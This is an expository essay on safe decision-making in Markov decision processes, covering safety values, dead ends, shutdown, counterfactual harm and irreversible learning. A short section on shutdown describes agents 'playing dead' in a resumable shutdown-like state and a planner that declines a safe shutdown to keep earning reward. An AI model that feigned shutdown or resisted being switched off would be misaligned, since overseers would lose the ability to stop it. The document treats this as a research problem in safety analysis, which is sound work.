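# Safe behaviour when an environment's dynamics are known and when they must be learned

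## Planners that know the environment and agents that must learn it

Many decisions come in sequences, in which each action changes what the next one can achieve. Operations researchers, control engineers and computer scientists model such problems as Markov decision processes, and mostly study how to collect the most reward. Safety also requires the decision-maker to avoid harmful outcomes that cannot be undone. How well it can do so depends heavily on whether it has a correct model of how its environment responds to its actions. A program that starts with such a model can work out before it acts whether harm is avoidable, while a program that starts without one has to learn how the environment responds and can cause harm in the process.

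### A delivery robot near a staircase

Suppose a robot carries parcels in an office building. It loads at a depot, drives to a landing at the top of a staircase, and continues to the office where it delivers. It then returns to the depot by a separate corridor for the next parcel. At the landing, it can cut straight across near the top step, which takes one minute, or detour through the kitchen, which takes three. When it cuts across, it sometimes falls down the stairs and breaks.

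A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of this kind of step-by-step choice. Its states are the situations that matter, here the depot, the landing, the office and the foot of the stairs. Its actions are what the robot can do in each state. At the landing it can cross or take the detour, and at the depot it can only drive on. The transition dynamics, written T(s, a, s′), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Suppose T(landing, cross, office) is 0.9, T(landing, cross, foot of the stairs) is 0.1, and the detour always reaches the office. The reward is a number attached to each step, here minus one for every minute spent and minus 1,000 for a fall. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the current state or the history so far. "Always detour" and "cross until the wheels first slip" are both policies.

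"Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. This is less restrictive than it seems, because a modeller can put whatever matters into the state. If a low battery makes the wheels slip, for example, the state can include the charge level. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that one can always expand the state until the restriction holds. An MDP also assumes that the agent, or decision-maker, sees which state it is in. When its sensors show only part of the state, the problem is different and much harder.

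Once T and a policy are fixed, the probability of any path through the states is a product with two factors for each step: the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state on the path. A robot that always crosses completes three deliveries without a fall with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Anyone who knows T can calculate the probability of any path this way before the robot moves.

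A planner is an agent that receives the true transition dynamics and computes a policy from them before acting. It "knows" its environment only in the sense that the program contains the right table of transition probabilities. It can know the odds that the next crossing will end in a fall, but not whether it will. Murphy notes that for small tables, dynamic programming (solving a long problem by combining the solutions of shorter ones) yields the best policy. Typically, though, nobody has the table. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) call the demand for precise probabilities a "restrictive assumption" and survey models that require only a set containing the true probabilities.

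### What a learner has to go on

A learner does not have T, so it must infer the dynamics from its own actions, recorded data, prior assumptions or someone's help. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents on reward, deals mostly with agents that learn from their own actions. These agents need to explore, which means sometimes taking an action for the information it will provide.

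Suppose the robot at the landing has taken the detour a few times and has never crossed. If it always chooses the action with the best record so far, it may detour for ever, because detouring gives it no data about crossing. This can happen even if crossing is perfectly safe and two minutes quicker.

The simplest remedy is a rule Murphy describes called ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action that currently looks best, and otherwise it picks an action at random. In Murphy's worked table, with ε at 0.1 and two actions, the agent still chooses an action with an estimated reward of 1 over one estimated at 9 about 5% of the time. The robot would therefore cross on about one in twenty visits to the landing, however bad the record of crossings looked. Other methods give the agent a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. They are more efficient, but the bonus for crossing is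 largest when the robot has never crossed, which is also when it knows least about the danger.

### Two ways for a step to be 10% dangerous

So far, the 10% chance of a fall has been a property of the floor. It could also reflect the agent's lack of knowledge about the floor, and the agent should behave differently in each case.

In the first case, the floor is polished, and the designers have measured that the wheels slip at random on one crossing in ten, causing a fall. In the second, nobody has measured anything. The landing may have a raised edge that tips the robot over every time, or it may have no edge, in which case crossing never fails. From what they know of the building, the designers put the probability of an edge at 10%. On a single crossing, both robots have a 10% chance of falling. Over twenty crossings, the robot on the polished floor has a 0.9^20, or about 12%, chance of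 never falling, while the other robot has a 90% chance. This is because one safe crossing rules out the edge but leaves the risk on the polished floor at 10% per crossing.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two forecasters of a coin. One believes that the coin lands heads two times in three. The other believes that it either always lands heads (probability 2/3) or never does (probability 1/3). Their forecasts for one toss are identical, but the first gives five tails in a row a probability of 1/243 and the second gives it 1/3. Scoring the forecasters on single tosses therefore cannot distinguish them. For an agent that does not know its environment, future outcomes are correlated, so each one gives information about the others.

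We can calculate the value of this information from the robot's rewards. Suppose the robot has 100 deliveries to make, each safe crossing saves two minutes, and a fall counts as 1,000 minutes lost. On the polished floor, the expected gain from a crossing is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1,000, a loss of about 98 minutes, so the robot should detour every time. With the possible edge, one trial crossing has a 0.9 probability of opening the short route for good. Its expected gain is 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000, or 80 minutes, so the trial is worth making. Having someone spend five minutes looking for the edge first is better, with an expected gain of 0.9 × 200 − 5, or 175 minutes. The same inspection would gain nothing on the polished floor, because the designers already know the probability of a fall. A designer who would not risk a fall to save any amount of time would send both robots through the kitchen,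 but would still want the landing inspected for an edge.

Researchers call the polished-floor kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the raised-edge kind epistemic. According to *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), aleatoric uncertainty persists even when the environment is known. In Tetris, the random shape of the next piece is aleatoric, whereas a designer who does not know which arcade game the agent will face has epistemic uncertainty. A learner usually has both. The survey *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same distinction to dangers. An agent can avoid an obstacle that never moves once it has learned enough, but a danger with a random outcome leaves some risk after any amount of learning.

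Structural engineers face the same problem when they estimate how often buildings fail. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, work through a structure whose strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, under a load that averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The failure probability is about 0.27% if those four numbers are exactly right, but if they are estimates, it has a spread of possible values. Li and colleagues warn that blending uncertainty about the numbers with the random variation in strength and load can seriously bias the analysis.

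The rule of thumb that evidence reduces ignorance but not chance has two qualifications. First, what counts as chance depends on how the situation is described. If the wheels slip only when the floor is wet, a robot with a moisture sensor can predict much of the "random" 10%. Second, ignorance shrinks only if the relevant evidence is available. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the usual equation of epistemic with reducible uncertainty, and cites Baan and colleagues (2023) for the observation that an uncertainty's source and its reducibility are separate matters. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes dropping both terms and asking which uncertainty would shrink, given how the data will actually arise. This seems the right question for safety. Unless a designer can inspect the landing or watch another robot of the same build go first,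 the robot will discover the edge by falling over it.

A learner can, in a sense, become a planner again if it starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the possible transition dynamics, and treats everything that has happened so far as part of the state. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes this construction. The dynamics of the enlarged problem are known because they follow from the belief and the rules of probability, so in principle it can be solved like any other MDP. The solution accounts for the value of information exactly as the raised-edge calculation did, but it is optimal only relative to the initial belief. If the designers gave the edge a probability of zero, the enlarged problem contains no edge, and the agent has no reason to look for one.

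### Harm states, safety value and ergodic environments

A harm state is one that counts as harm and cannot be undone once entered, such as the foot of the stairs. The designer decides which states count as harm, and T does not determine this. The state must also record harm that has already happened. If the robot knocks a visitor down the stairs and drives on to the office, describing the state only as "office" would drop the injury from the model at the next step.

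The safety value of a state, V(s), is the highest probability, over all policies, of never entering a harm state from there under given dynamics. The idea is standard in the theory of MDPs: *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) treats the case of a single state that the decision-maker wants to avoid with as high a probability as possible. Safety values satisfy the equation

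V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), summing over the next states s′, with V(s) = 0 in harm states.

The safety value of a state is the average safety value of the states its best action can lead to. At the landing, crossing gives 0.9 × V(office) + 0.1 × 0 and the detour gives V(office), so the detour is the best action. The calculation does not include rewards. It also has no discount factor, the multiplier that makes later rewards count for less in ordinary MDP calculations, so a fall in the thousandth week lowers V as much as a fall today.

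Without the discount, the equation alone no longer determines the safety value. The depot always leads to the landing, the landing always leads by the detour to the office, and the office always leads back to the depot. The equation therefore requires only that these three states have equal values, so 0, 0.5 and 1 all satisfy it. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) notes the same difficulty for a closely related equation. The safety value is the largest solution between 0 and 1, and a planner can compute it by working backwards from the harm states. A planner that mistakenly used the all-zero solution would treat disaster as certain everywhere.

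Safety values can support conclusions about every possible policy, including those nobody has tried. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) defines, for a tolerated risk α, the set of states from which some policy keeps the probability of harm at or below α. From any state outside that set, no policy can do so. These conclusions are only as reliable as the transition function T they are based on.

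An ergodic environment is one in which every state can be reached from every other, so any mistake can be undone. No environment that contains a harm state, in the sense above, is ergodic, because there is no way out of that state. A non-ergodic environment need not contain a harm state, though. A skier who descends into a valley with no lift cannot get back but may be unharmed. Ergodicity matters because learning theory relies on it. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, complain that almost all exploration methods assume it as a harmless technicality, although most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place.

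Their paper also shows why a learner cannot simply average over the possible dynamics and then plan. Suppose the robot drives through a fire door that either always opens from the far side or never does, with even odds. In the averaged model, the door opens on half of all pushes, so a robot that keeps pushing eventually gets out with probability 1, when its real chance is 50%. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a pair of small MDPs in which repeating one action is unsafe under the belief but safe under the averaged dynamics. Averaging errs the other way for the raised edge, turning a 90% chance of surviving twenty crossings into 12%.

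A safety figure therefore means little unless we know where the dynamics used to calculate it came from. The planner takes its dynamics from a table assumed to be correct, while the learner relies on what it has tried, read, assumed or heard from others. What can each conclude about its possible futures, and on what grounds?

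## A planner that finds harm in every future

A planner can sometimes prove that no policy avoids harm.

Suppose a driverless vehicle has stopped on a road across a flood plain, and the water is rising. Call this state S. The vehicle acts once a minute and has three options. It can drive through the stream ahead, which leads to safe ground with probability 0.9 and to harm (the water sweeps the vehicle away) with probability 0.1. It can climb to a ridge, R, where the only action is to go down the far side. Going down leads to safe ground with probability 0.8 and to harm with probability 0.2. Or it can wait, which leaves it at S with probability 0.95 and leads to harm with probability 0.05.

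### Working backwards from harm

The safety value is 0 in the harm state and 1 on safe ground. At R the vehicle has no choice to make, so V(R) is 0.8. At S, the planner takes the largest of three numbers:

V(S) = max(0.9, 0.8, 0.95 × V(S))

Waiting cannot give the maximum, because V(S) would then equal 0.95 × V(S), which is impossible for a positive number. So V(S) is 0.9, and the safest policy is to drive at once. Waiting one minute and then driving gives 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. Waiting forever has value 0, because the chance of surviving falls to 36% after 20 minutes and 0.6% after 100, and approaches 0.

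In larger problems a planner gets the same answer by repeated sweeps. It gives every state except harm a value of 1, then applies the equation to all states in each sweep. After n sweeps, the value at S is the best chance of surviving the next n minutes. Here the first four sweeps give 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and 0.9, and the value then stays at 0.9. The third value is misleadingly high because the plan that achieves it, waiting twice and then climbing, leaves the vehicle on the ridge. That plan's chance of surviving for good is only 0.9025 × 0.8, or about 72%. A planner that looked only three minutes ahead would put off the danger and end up worse than if it had driven straight away.

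Now suppose the stream becomes impassable, which removes "drive", and the far side of the ridge collapses, so that R leads only to harm. V(R) falls to 0, and the equation for S becomes V(S) = max(0, 0.95 × V(S)). The only solution is 0, so the planner has proved that every policy ends in harm without trying any of them. Climbing brings harm sooner, in two minutes, compared with an average of 20 minutes (1 divided by 0.05) for waiting.

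The planner can therefore reach three conclusions. If the safety value is 1, some policy is certain to avoid harm, as waiting would be if the water stopped rising. If it is between 0 and 1, some risk is unavoidable but the choice of policy still matters, as it did between driving and climbing. If it is 0, every policy leads to harm, so the safety value gives the planner no reason to choose one over another.

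Whether a state's safety value is exactly 0 or exactly 1 depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. In an MDP with finitely many states, a state has a positive safety value only if the agent has some chance of reaching a set of states where it can stay for ever at no risk. To prove a value of 0, the planner only has to check that the agent cannot reach such a set. Waiting in S does not qualify, because each minute carries some risk. If that risk were one in a million per minute instead of one in twenty, the vehicle would last almost two years on average and survive any given day with a probability of about 99.9%, but its safety value would still be 0. For any practical decision, a planner should therefore report how long harm can be delayed as well as the safety value.

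### What the proof depends on

The proof is only as good as three inputs: the dynamics, the list of actions and the definition of harm.

Suppose the table leaves out a rescue helicopter that has a 5% chance each minute of lifting the waiting vehicle to safety. With the helicopter included, waiting leads to safety with probability 0.05, to harm with probability 0.05 and back to S with probability 0.9. The equation becomes V(S) = 0.05 + 0.9 × V(S), which gives V(S) = 0.5. Omitting the 5% chance of rescue makes the planner calculate that harm is certain, when the vehicle has an even chance of reaching safety.

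A missing action can do more damage. If the stream is still passable but nobody listed "drive", the planner will prove that V(S) is 0 when its true value is 0.9. The proof covers every policy that combines the listed actions, but not policies that use an action the designers never thought of, such as a radio call. This is a limitation wherever people can improvise.

The definition of harm matters just as much. Suppose climbing over the collapsed ridge wrecks the vehicle but leaves its passengers unhurt. V(S) is 0 if a wrecked vehicle counts as harm, but 1 if only injuries count, because climbing is then safe. The definition also has to stay fixed during the calculation, because a program that could redefine harm whenever it found no safe option could always make some option count as safe.

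A learner does not know any of these inputs for certain, so any 0 it computes is an estimate. Researchers have searched hospital records for patients whom no treatment could have saved. A controller that starts with a very uncertain model may classify every action as unsafe when many are harmless.

### When every policy has infinite cost

Most planning programs minimise the expected total cost of reaching a goal rather than compute safety values. They use a model called the stochastic shortest path problem, in which every action has a cost. The model assumes that at least one policy reaches the goal with certainty.

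Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, studied planning without that assumption. A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. An agent in a dead end accumulates cost forever, so any policy with some chance of entering one has an infinite expected cost. At S, a 10% chance and a 20% chance of entering a dead end both give an infinite expected cost, so the planner has no reason to prefer driving to climbing, or either of them to waiting for the water.

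Maximising the probability of reaching the goal avoids this problem. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) gives an example with a single decision, in which one action reaches the goal with probability 1/2, another with probability 3/4, and both otherwise lead to a dead end. The shortest-path problem has no solution there, but the best probability of reaching the goal is 3/4. A planner that considers only this probability ranks a direct route and a very long one equally if both are certain to arrive, so it also needs some way to account for action costs.

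Kolobov and colleagues define three classes of problem. In the first, dead ends exist but the agent can avoid them from its known starting state. The ordinary objective still works, although some standard algorithms fail because they try to calculate the infinite costs of dead ends the agent would never enter.

The finite-penalty class covers problems with unavoidable dead ends, where reaching one has a finite penalty, D. For example, someone remembers on the day of a concert in another city that they have an expensive ticket. A business jet would almost certainly get them there, and an ordinary flight with a connection might not. Since missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, the ordinary flight is the sensible choice.

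The infinite-penalty class is for problems such as climbing Everest, where the climbers consider death worse than any finite cost. The planner first finds the highest possible probability of reaching the goal and discards every action that falls short of it. Among the remaining policies, it picks the one with the lowest expected cost over the runs that succeed.

The table applies these criteria to S in its original form, with a cost of 1 per minute and D = 100.

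| Policy at S | Expected cost with no price on harm | Expected cost with D = 100 | Probability of reaching safe ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | infinite | 11 | 0.9 |
| Climb | infinite | 22 | 0.8 |
| Wait for ever | infinite | 120 | 0 |

Both repairs put driving first, but they need not agree in general. Kolobov and colleagues give an example in which one action reaches the goal for certain at a cost of 3, while another costs 1 and has a 50% chance of ending in a dead end. With a penalty of D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so the planner is indifferent between them. With any smaller penalty it prefers the riskier action. Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem has a threshold for D above which the finite-penalty and infinite-penalty answers coincide, but they know of no principled way to choose D in advance. In their experiments, D = 500 was enough on every test problem,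 and the finite-penalty version ran at least ten times faster.

All of these criteria concern reaching a goal, which is not the same as avoiding harm. The two coincide at S because waiting there always ends in harm. If the water stopped rising, waiting would be safe, but the best chance of reaching safe ground would still be 0.9. A planner that maximised that chance would accept a 10% risk of harm rather than stay on a dry road for ever. The designer can prevent this by making "unharmed on the road" a goal state too, if that outcome is acceptable.

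### A hopeful state that costs more than a hopeless one

Charging D for entering a dead end also has a less obvious flaw. Suppose a state has one action, which reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. If the action costs ε(D + 1), the expected cost of the state is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε.

The penalty for a dead end is only D, so the planner prefers a state from which it cannot reach the goal to one from which it has a small chance of reaching it.

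Kolobov and colleagues write that raising the penalty D cannot remove the paradox, because the state's cost always exceeds D by ε. That holds only because the action's cost in their example rises with D. With ε = 0.01 and D = 100, the action costs 1.01 and the state costs 100.01. If the action's cost stays at 1.01 and D rises to 200, the state costs 199.01, which is less than the penalty. A large enough D therefore removes the paradox for any particular state, but no single D works for all problems.

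Their fix is to let the agent give up. Wherever the expected cost of continuing is D or more, the agent stops and incurs a penalty of D, so the expected cost from any state is at most D. This is mathematically the same as giving every state an action that leads to the goal at a cost of D, which turns the problem back into an ordinary shortest-path problem that standard algorithms can solve.

The repair assumes that stopping is possible everywhere and always carries the same penalty. This is reasonable for staying home from a concert, but it poorly describes a climber in a storm or a vehicle halfway across a stream, because stopping doesn't get either of them out of the situation.

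The difference matters most when the safety value is 0. At S without "drive", the average cost is 2 + 100 for climbing and 20 + 100 for waiting, so giving up, at 100, has the lowest cost. If giving up is only a device in the model and the vehicle has to climb or wait, the planner climbs. Harm adds 100 whenever it happens, and each minute before it adds 1, so the cost of time, which has nothing to do with safety, makes the planner choose the action that leads to harm sooner. A discount factor would have the opposite effect, because later harm would count for less.

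The infinite-penalty criterion does not help either. When no policy can reach the goal, Kolobov and colleagues set the second part of the score to zero for all of them, so they all tie. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a variant that also counts the cost of failed runs before the goal becomes unreachable. At S, the goal is already unreachable, so the policies tie again. These criteria can rank policies when some risk is unavoidable, but not when harm is certain.

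### Choosing a success probability instead of a penalty

Putting safety strictly first can sacrifice a lot of efficiency for a small gain in safety. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2025), in *Compromis entre sécurité et efficacité*, give the example of a traveller who triples their journey time to raise the chance of arriving from 95% to 96%. They prefer to let the user set an acceptable probability of success, p, and have the planner work out how strongly to reward reaching the goal.

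Their starting point is an existing model in which a run has a utility that falls as its cost rises, plus a bonus K if it reaches the goal. Let P* be the best achievable probability of success. Let U_safe be the average utility of successful runs, before the bonus, under the safest policy, and let U_fast be the highest such average under any policy. If we give failed runs a utility of 0, a policy that succeeds less often than p scores less than p(U_fast + K). The safest policy scores P*(U_safe + K). The second score is higher, and so the best policy must meet the threshold, whenever

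K > (p × U_fast − P* × U_safe) / (P* − p).

With P* = 0.9, U_safe = 0.2 and U_fast = 0.8, a threshold of 0.85 requires a bonus of 10, and a threshold of 0.89 requires 53.2. The bonus grows without limit as p approaches P*, and the formula does not apply to thresholds of P* or above. The planner therefore has to know P* before it can guarantee any threshold. If P* is 0, as at S without "drive", it cannot guarantee any.

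Roche and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated river that carries swimmers towards a waterfall. The agent could swim straight away or first walk upstream, as far as a bridge. Every policy met its threshold, but the policies were more cautious than they needed to be. This is unsurprising, since the proof compares the safest policy with a bound that possibly no single policy can reach. *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) reports that the approach had significantly lower costs than a method that always puts safety first, on aircraft routing and a block-stacking problem.

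*Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) also describes a "failure-seeking bias" in methods that let the agent give up without a penalty. In its example, a planner chooses between two routes. The safe route always reaches the goal, at a cost of 20. The risky route reaches it 40% of the time, at a cost of 25, and otherwise hits a dead end at a cost of 5. Even with a penalty of 10 for failure, the risky route has an expected cost of 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 15, or 19. The planner therefore chooses it, although it fails more often and has a higher cost when it succeeds, because a failure adds up to only 15. With no penalty, the expected cost would be 13.

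A penalty above about 11.7 would correct this example, but no single setting works well across problems. On a puzzle in which a car with few spare tyres crosses a grid, a penalty of 50 produced a success probability of about 0.94 even though the user had set a threshold of only 0.15. A penalty of 100 led to complete safety whatever the threshold. With penalties of 5 or 20, the threshold affected the result, but the penalty still influenced the route.

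The researchers propose requiring a success probability of at least p and minimising the average cost of successful runs only. They argue that if a firefighting drone crashes after ten seconds, those ten seconds do not matter, only how many drones arrive and how quickly. In the example, the safe route wins with an average cost of 20 against 25. Across the seven river problems, the method reduced this cost by an average of 23% to 50% compared with the safest policy.

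I think this replaces one failure-seeking bias with another, and the paper's equations support that view. Suppose nine runs in ten reach the goal at a cost of 10, and the tenth is delayed and arrives at a cost of 100. The average cost of a successful run is 19. If the planner steers delayed runs into a dead end, the average drops to 10, and the success probability of 0.9 still satisfies a user who asked for 0.8. This may be acceptable for drones that carry nobody, but it clearly is not for a vehicle with passengers, where the designer would need to penalize failures directly.

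All of this work assumes that the planner knows the true dynamics. *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Pereira and de Barros, 2026) adapts the finite penalty for agents that must learn them.

### Switching off

Shutdown is the physical counterpart of giving up. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) models it as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave once it enters them. In these states, the agent may have turned itself off or handed control to people for the rest of the run.

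If shutdown is harmless and available, the safety value is 1, and a planner that returned 0 had an incomplete list of actions. If shutdown is harmful, including it does not change the result. Turning off the engine at S does not stop the water, so for the vehicle it is the same as waiting. The definition of good shutdown behaviour in Carey and Everitt (2023), which Gunter and colleagues cite, includes a separate condition that shutting down is never harmful. A designer has to establish this for each state, since shutdown is harmless for a parcel robot in a corridor but not for a ventilator.

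An agent may also choose shutdown because of how its designers set the rewards. Gunter and colleagues describe a result by Martin and colleagues (2016) in which an optimal agent that knows its environment heads immediately for an inescapable "death" state, because that state gives zero reward and all others give negative rewards. The agent would do the same in a harmless environment with the same rewards, so its choice has little to do with danger. Gunter and colleagues remark that such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful.

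Positive rewards can have the reverse effect. Suppose that the vehicle at S, without "drive", earns 1 for each minute it operates and can now shut down harmlessly for a reward of 0. Waiting earns 20 on average before harm occurs. If the penalty for harm is 10, waiting is worth 10, so the planner waits even though harm is certain. If the penalty is 30, waiting is worth −10 and the planner shuts down. A planner with a perfect model can therefore reject a safe way out, even when it has a proof that every other future ends in harm.

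The safety of shutdown also depends on whether it is permanent. Gunter and colleagues say an agent is "playing dead" when it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state. Suppose the switched-off vehicle has a one in 10,000 chance each minute of restarting at S and then waiting there. If the restart cannot be prevented and S has a safety value of 0, "off" also has a safety value of 0, even though harm would take about a week to arrive on average.

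Gunter and colleagues prove a more reassuring result for agents that do not play dead. If every policy within ε of the best possible reward shuts down in fewer than N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps. The guarantee concerns whether the agent reaches the shutdown state, and whether that state is a good one depends on whoever defined it.

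### Harm compared with a default

When every future contains harm, one remaining option is to compare actions by how much harm the agent would add. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action as how much worse off it leaves a person than a default action would have. They count only the cases where the person is worse off and average over them. A planner can then subtract λ times this harm from an action's ordinary score, where λ sets how much more weight causing harm gets than failing to help.

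The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so a planner that considers only recovery is indifferent between them. But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, while half of the 20% that treatment 2 kills would have lived untreated. With no treatment as the default, the harm is therefore 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

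We can apply the same idea to S without "drive". If the only outcomes are "harmed" and "unharmed", it doesn't distinguish between the actions, because the vehicle ends up harmed under all of them, including the default. It works only if the outcomes come in degrees, so we count minutes of survival. If waiting is the default, climbing does an average harm of 18.05 minutes, because waiting would have let the vehicle survive longer in 90.25% of cases, by 20 minutes on average. Waiting does no harm by definition, so the planner waits. This restores a sensible ranking among policies that all have a safety value of 0. If climbing is the default, waiting does an average harm of 0.05 minutes, because the water has a 5% chance of arriving one minute before the ridge would have killed the vehicle. Waiting also brings an average benefit of 18.05 minutes, so a planner with a moderate λ still waits. With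 a λ above 360, it would climb.

Whether an action counts as harm therefore depends largely on the choice of default, which is a moral judgement that the mathematics does not supply. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If Alice is a friend, the natural default is no gift, so she does not harm him. If she is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid, the default is handing over the clubs, so she harms him by keeping them.

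Comparison with a default can also excuse too much. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. Bob would have lost them anyway, so under the simple definition the robbery does no harm. In an environment with a safety value of 0, this excuse covers nearly everything. Richens and colleagues respond by holding Eve's behaviour fixed and counting only the direct effect of Alice's action, which makes the robbery harmful again. But sometimes the indirect effect is the reason for acting. In another of their cases, Alice can shoot Bob painlessly before Eve tortures him to death, and many people would say that this does not harm him. The case has the same causal structure as one in which a thief takes one dollar from Bob and so prevents another thief from taking two, where most people would say that the first thief does harm him. The causal structure therefore does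 not determine which effects to count, and somebody has to decide.

Comparing actions directly with one another, without a fixed default, can also rank them in a circle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three tuberculosis treatments, A, B and C, for which B is less harmful than A, C is less harmful than B, and C is more harmful than A. To see how this can happen, suppose three equally common types of patient live for 3, 2 and 1 years under treatment A, for 1, 3 and 2 years under B, and for 2, 1 and 3 years under C. Moving from A to B shortens the lives of only a third of patients, and so does moving from B to C, but moving from A to C shortens the lives of two thirds. Measuring every action against a single default avoids the circle because each action then gets one number. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which also avoids it.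 However, expected utility cannot separate the two treatments in the example of Richens and colleagues.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to sequences of decisions. At each step, it measures the share of individuals for whom the action that is better on average leads to a worse outcome than the alternative would have. This share can be large even when the average gain is positive.

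To calculate any of these quantities, the planner needs more than the transition dynamics. T gives the probability of recovery with treatment and the probability without it, but not the proportion of patients who would recover only without it. If 80% of patients recover with treatment and 50% recover without it, the proportion of all patients who die with treatment but would have lived without it could be anywhere between 0 and 20%. Richens and colleagues assume a full causal model, which determines this proportion, and say that one can calculate an upper bound on the harm without such a model.

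Researchers disagree about whether the extra model is necessary. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies to Mueller and Pearl's argument that only counterfactual analysis can detect certain harmful treatments. It argues that their comparison was uneven, because they used some of the available data only in the counterfactual analysis, and it proves that under their assumptions the two approaches always agree about harm. The equivalent in an MDP is to include the cause of death in the state. T alone then shows that treatment 2 kills 20% of patients and treatment 1 kills none. This ranks the treatments correctly, but it counts twice as many deaths as the counterfactual measure, because half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would otherwise have died of the disease. Richens and colleagues prove that such fixes have a limit. For any fixed score that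 depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, the environment can change so that maximising the score leads to needlessly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains after the change.

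## A learner with one safe action and one ruinous action

A planner with a correct table can prove that harm is unavoidable, whereas a learner can have a perfectly safe action available without any evidence of which action it is.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this situation to a single decision called "Heaven or Hell". One of the agent's two actions leads to Heaven, where it collects a high reward for ever, and the other leads to Hell, where it collects a low reward for ever. The delivery robot would face this problem in front of two identical doors if one opened onto the office and the other onto an empty lift shaft. Hutter (2000) used the example earlier, under almost the same name, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* to show that no single program can do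 well in every environment.

### Why no learning method solves it

Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0. In environment A, action 1 leads to Heaven and action 2 to Hell. In environment B, the two actions are swapped. Before its first action, the agent has seen nothing that differs between A and B, so it must choose action 1 with the same probability, p, in both.

An agent's regret is how much less reward it collects than a reference policy that starts from the same state. Here the reference policy knows the environment, goes to Heaven and collects T over T steps. In A, the agent goes to Hell with probability 1 − p, so its expected regret is (1 − p)T. In B its expected regret is pT. The two add up to T, so the larger is at least T/2. Tossing a coin gives exactly T/2 in both environments, and any other choice of p does worse in one of them. (Plaut and colleagues put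 the regret of an agent in Hell at T − 1, because in their version the difference in reward starts one step later.)

Learning theorists usually consider a problem learnable if some algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. In Heaven or Hell the average loss stays at half the maximum reward however long the agent runs. Better statistics or more computing power cannot help, because the agent makes its only important choice before it receives any data. It learns which environment it is in from its first observation, but by then it can no longer use that information.

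A planner has a safety value of 1 in both A and B, since it knows which door to take. The best any learner can guarantee across the two is a 1/2 probability of staying out of Hell. A designer could therefore be certain that the robot's safety value is 1 without knowing which door is safe.

Not knowing the environment does much less damage when the learner can recover from its mistakes. Hutter's paper also describes a task with N possible outputs, only one of which earns any reward. A learner may need N − 1 failed attempts to find it, but it can always try again. With 1,000 outputs and a million steps, it loses at most 0.1% of the possible reward. In Heaven or Hell, which has only two actions, the guaranteed loss is 50%.

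Adding a harmless third option still leaves regret that grows linearly with T. Suppose the robot can stay in the corridor for a known reward of 1/2 per step or try one untested door, which leads to either Heaven or Hell. Let K be the step at which it tries the door, with K = T + 1 if it never does. Until then the two environments look the same, so the robot waits equally long in both. If the door leads to Heaven, the robot has lost 1/2 on each of the K − 1 steps it waited. If the door leads to Hell, it loses 1/2 on each of the T − K + 1 steps that remain. The two losses add up to T/2, so the regret is at least T/4 in one of the environments.

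The robot that never opens the door is safe, but its regret is T/2 if Heaven was behind the door. Missing Heaven adds as much regret as falling into Hell. A designer whose only aim is to avoid harm can accept the missed reward and keep the robot in the corridor, as long as somebody already knows the corridor is safe.

*Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) shows the same obstacle in a practical setting, where a decision-maker hands out limited resources and its decisions change its later state. If the designers tell the algorithm which group of states to aim for and how to get there, its regret can stay below a constant under some further conditions. Without that information, every algorithm has regret proportional to T − 1 in at least one of two versions of the problem that the paper constructs.

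### How learning theory usually avoids the problem

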